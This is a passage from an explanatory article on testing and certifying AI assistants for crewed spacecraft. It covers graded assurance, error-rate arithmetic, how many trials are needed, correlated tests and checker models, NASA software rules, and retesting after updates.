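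She concludes that AI should be a "bounded, transparent, and human-centered collaborator". A bounded system has fixed limits on what it may do. In the written comments, one respondent asked for clear instructions on working without AI, in case a micrometeorite hit the server and its backups. Another would accept a system that could not explain every decision if tests showed it did better than people. That condition is sound because a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer, but a trial can measure whether people do better with its help.

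### More evidence where errors do more harm

Anderson recommends graded assurance, which means testing a system more rigorously when more depends on it. Similarly, her respondents mostly accepted only minimal risk from AI failures in life support, navigation and emergencies, but were more willing to accept moderate or severe risk in scientific experiments.

The chance of catching an error matters as well as the harm it could do. The two can be combined:

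permitted error rate = permitted rate of harm / (share of errors nobody catches × share of uncaught errors that do harm)

Suppose a crew accepts harm in at most one use out of 10,000. The other figures in this table are also invented.

| Function | Errors nobody catches in time | Uncaught errors that do harm | Permitted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a manual page | 10% | 1% | 1 in 10 |
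| Proposing a repair | 50% | 20% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Commanding a valve | 100% | 50% | 1 in 5,000 |

Under these assumptions, a search tool that finds the wrong page one time in ten would be safe enough, although the crew might soon stop using it. Developers could test it with real questions and check that it always displays the approved revision.

For repairs, specialists would have to judge whole answers, including any missing steps. Developers would have to give operators some wrong proposals to test whether they really notice half of them. Half may be optimistic, since physicians in one experiment kept only about a third of their correct answers when a source seemed to support the assistant's wrong one. If operators caught only a third of the wrong proposals, the permitted error rate would fall to about 1 in 1,300.

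A model that commands a valve goes beyond decision support. Engineers can make this control safer with an interlock, a conventional program that blocks commands under unsafe conditions. An interlock that stopped 99% of wrong commands would raise the model's permitted error rate from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. Much of the evidence needed would then concern the interlock, which is easier to test because it follows a short list of fixed rules. The interlock would still fail if it relied on a faulty pressure sensor.

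An AI system's grade depends on the situation as much as on the software, because people have less time to catch errors in an emergency. Anderson therefore proposes assessing whether an AI is fit for a particular task, mission phase and level of human involvement.

### From simulation to flight

Developers usually start with simulation, where a failure hurts nobody. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Space Robot Operations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that real mission data are scarce, especially records of failures, and that trial and error in orbit is expensive and potentially hazardous.

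Wang and colleagues describe what different tests of space robots can and cannot reproduce. A similar sequence for an AI adviser might look like this:

| Stage | What it adds | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Many faults, including deadly ones | Anything missing from the simulator |
| Flight computer with simulated data | Real speed and memory limits | Real sensors and users |
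| Heat, vacuum and radiation tests | Effects of space on the computer | Whether the advice is good |
| Practice habitat | Crews with noise, fatigue and delays | Weightlessness and real danger |
| Shadow mode | Live data from a real vehicle | How people respond to the advice |
| Limited use in flight | The crew and system together | Rare emergencies |

Later stages can reveal faults that engineers did not expect. Wang and colleagues describe the LeLaR flight experiment, in which software pointed a small satellite by commanding its reaction wheels. Flight data showed that the wheels sometimes took up to about 20 seconds to start. The engineers compared the commands, the wheel speeds and the satellite's movements to distinguish these delays from false readings.

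The satellite also had an independent monitor that would stop the controller if it exceeded set limits. The monitor never had to intervene, so the flight did not show whether it would work in a real emergency. Stopping the controller was reasonable for this satellite because it could still generate enough power while tumbling. A crew needs a fallback when its assistant stops, such as a paper checklist it has practised with.

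Success at one stage of a task doesn't guarantee success at the next. Wang and colleagues warn that a robot that approaches a satellite correctly in ground tests may still fail when it makes contact. Similarly, an assistant that retrieves procedures well may be poor at diagnosing faults. Developers should therefore decide before each stage what the system has to achieve, so that they are not tempted to lower the standard after a disappointing result. NASA's electronic software handbook (2026) gives projects such criteria for entering and completing each major review.

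### What NASA requires and what it only advises

NASA's general software rules, set out in *NASA Software Engineering Requirements* (NPR 7150.2D; NASA, 2022), also apply to AI. The document uses "shall" for obligations and "should" for recommendations. This version is in force until 8 March 2027. NASA plans to replace it with version E but does not appear to have issued it yet.

The rules divide software into six classes, from A for spacecraft that carry people to F for ordinary business software. Research prototypes usually belong in the lower classes, so an assistant that met the rules for a prototype would have to meet stricter ones before it became part of a crewed spacecraft's software. Projects can get approval to skip requirements if they record the risk and their reasons. For software with medical implications, such as CMO-DA, that approval must come from NASA's Chief Health and Medical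 Officer. Outside companies must follow the rules only as far as their contracts specify.

NASA requires independent verification and validation for projects in its highest category and some in the second. A separate NASA facility does this work with its own funding and management, which makes it harder for a project that is late or over budget to cut back the checks.

Another set of rules, NASA's *Spaceflight Human-System Standard*, volume 2, covers the equipment that crews use. NASA (2026) approved the latest version, revision F, on 14 July 2026. It includes sections on analysing the crew's tasks, analysing human errors and testing designs repeatedly during development. These are all relevant to an AI assistant, but the only new requirement in revision F concerns the cabin atmosphere.

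NASA's specific guidance on AI is in its software handbook, which NASA describes as "practical guidance" for meeting the binding rules. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* recommends that projects limit AI to uses that are not safety-critical unless the responsible authority has approved a safety case. A safety case is a documented argument that covers the hazards (such as hallucinations), the measures against them, the conditions of use and the remaining risk.

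NASA also advises developers to have an AI system decline to answer, or refer the question to a person, when its confidence is low. Projects should monitor the system in use and be able to return to an earlier version. They should also measure how often people override the AI, but this figure is hard to interpret alone because few overrides could mean that the advice is good or that people no longer check it.

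NASA writes that a project may use AI in safety-critical code if it develops and vets a plan, although there is still no provable way to certify AI for safety-critical uses. These positions are compatible if the safety case relies on other protections, such as an interlock, rather than on proof that the model is correct.

An AI adviser can be safety-critical even when a person makes the decision, because that person may lack the time or knowledge to check the advice, as a medical officer who is not a doctor often would. Each NASA project sets the error rate it will accept and then has to work out how many tests would show that the system meets it.

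### How many trials are enough

The 95% upper bound, already applied to Booz Allen's assistant, is the failure rate p at which a system would have only a 5% chance of passing n independent trials in a row:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is good for 30 or more trials, but fewer trials require the exact formula.

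| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 15,000 | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 |

For two trials, such as Perseverance's two AI-planned drives, the bound is 1 − √0.05, or 78%. Two successes are too few to rule out even a very high failure rate, though the bound doesn't imply that such drives are likely to fail. Ten successes out of ten, the engineer's test taken literally, would still be compatible with a system that fails about a quarter of the time.

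In the invented example of graded assurance, the search tool would need about 30 trials without an error, the repair adviser 3,000, and the valve controller 15,000. If a specialist needed ten minutes to judge each proposed repair, judging 3,000 would take 500 hours. With the interlock, the valve controller would need only about 150 trials, plus separate tests of the interlock.

If the system fails once in n trials, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take roughly 4,700 trials. Developers can't fix the fault and keep counting the earlier successes, because the repaired system is a different one.

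Real emergencies are too rare to provide enough cases for testing. At the ISS's rate of urgent diagnoses, collecting 3,000 would take more than 1,700 years. Developers therefore have to use simulated emergencies or show that other safeguards would catch the system's errors.

### When thousands of tests count as a few

The formula works only if the trials are independent and representative of real use. Suppose a developer takes 30 life-support faults and generates 100 versions of each by slightly changing the wording and readings. The resulting 3,000 tests are not independent, because an assistant that handles one version of a fault correctly will probably handle most of the others correctly.

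Survey statisticians use a formula for this kind of repetition that gives a rough idea of the loss:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each fault, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 3,000 tests, 100 versions and a ρ of 0.5, the effective number of tests is about 59. The upper bound is then about 5%, or 50 times the 0.1% calculated from the raw count. If all versions of a fault gave the same result, the effective number would be only 30.

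Synthetic scenarios are also limited to what their makers thought of. A simulator may include sensors that go dead, for example, but omit real faults such as slow drift or a failure that disappears whenever someone inspects the sensor. NASA warns that training or testing a model on simulated data compounds the errors of two approximations, the simulation and the model. Running more tests in the same simulator would narrow the bound but not correct these errors.

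An overall score can also hide a lack of evidence about the cases that matter. A set of 3,000 questions may include only 20 about emergencies. If the assistant answers all 20 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate in emergencies is 14%, however well it does on the other 2,980. A perfect result on all 135 simulated missions in EVA-Bench would give a bound of 2.2%, which would hold only if those missions were independent and typical of real ones.

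Developers can get more from the same effort by testing more kinds of faults and fewer versions of each. People outside the team can write some of the test cases and keep them secret until the final test.

### A second model may make the same mistake

Many developers would like to have a second model check the first one's answers. The value of this check depends on how often the second model is wrong about the same cases:

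P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong)

A model's accuracy alone doesn't show how well it can check another model's answers. Suppose two models each get 50 of the same 1,000 questions wrong, so both are 95% accurate. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only two or three questions. If they instead give the same wrong answer to 30 questions, the second model will approve those 30, and about 12 times as many errors will get through.

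Models may share errors because they were trained on similar texts. They may also receive the same outdated page or false sensor reading, so even two very different models can give the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues note a similar weakness in duplicate computers, which can all have the same fault.

NASA suggests comparing several generated answers as one way to detect uncertainty. This can expose a guess, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

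If the same AI model helped write both an assistant's instructions and its test questions, it could leave the same fault out of both, and the tests would not reveal the omission. NASA, which has used AI to help update its guidance on software test plans, advises that qualified people review anything AI drafts.

Developers should test a checker on answers that the first model got wrong. Even if the checker caught all 50 wrong answers in the example, it could be missing up to about 6% of such errors, at 95% confidence. A check based on different evidence, such as a reading from a handheld meter, is less likely to repeat the first model's mistake than another model with the same inputs.

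### After an update

A change to a system's model, prompt, search index or processor can alter its answers, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Wang and colleagues describe a network that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from camera data. When researchers compressed it to run on a low-power chip, the number of estimates they had to reject rose from 1 to 162 out of 35,889, and the average error score for the rest almost tripled.

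Strictly speaking, the count of successful trials restarts at zero after every change, but in practice engineers can keep some of the evidence if they can show that the change has limited effects. After correcting one page of a manual, for example, they could test the questions that depend on that page and a sample of the others. A new language model could change any answer, so it would need the full set of tests.

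An update can make a system more accurate on average and still introduce new errors. Suppose the old version answers 50 out of 1,000 questions wrongly and the new one only 35. The update may have corrected 25 answers and made 10 correct ones wrong. If one of those 10 concerns an ammonia leak, the crew may be worse off, particularly if they learned in training to trust the assistant on that subject. Developers need to examine every answer that has changed from right to wrong. They also need some new questions for each test, because if they keep adjusting a system until it passes the same ones, they no longer learn how it will do on others.

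One of Anderson's respondents wanted to freeze the flight version so that it stayed identical to a copy on the ground. Engineers could then reproduce a fault on Earth and test a correction before sending it to the ship. Anderson expects the AI to keep learning during the mission and proposes regular checks, perhaps weekly, monthly or after each update. But if the system keeps changing between checks, the crew may be using a version that no one has checked.

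Freezing the model is therefore the safer choice for hazardous work. The crew can still receive new procedures if the assistant retrieves them from a separate library, though engineers would have to retest the affected answers.

Returning to an earlier version of the software can also leave a system with outdated records. Wang and colleagues point out that after such a change, a robot's stored information has to match its current physical state. A restored assistant might have a record of a valve as open when the crew has since closed it, so the crew would need to check such records against the ship's actual state before using the assistant's advice.
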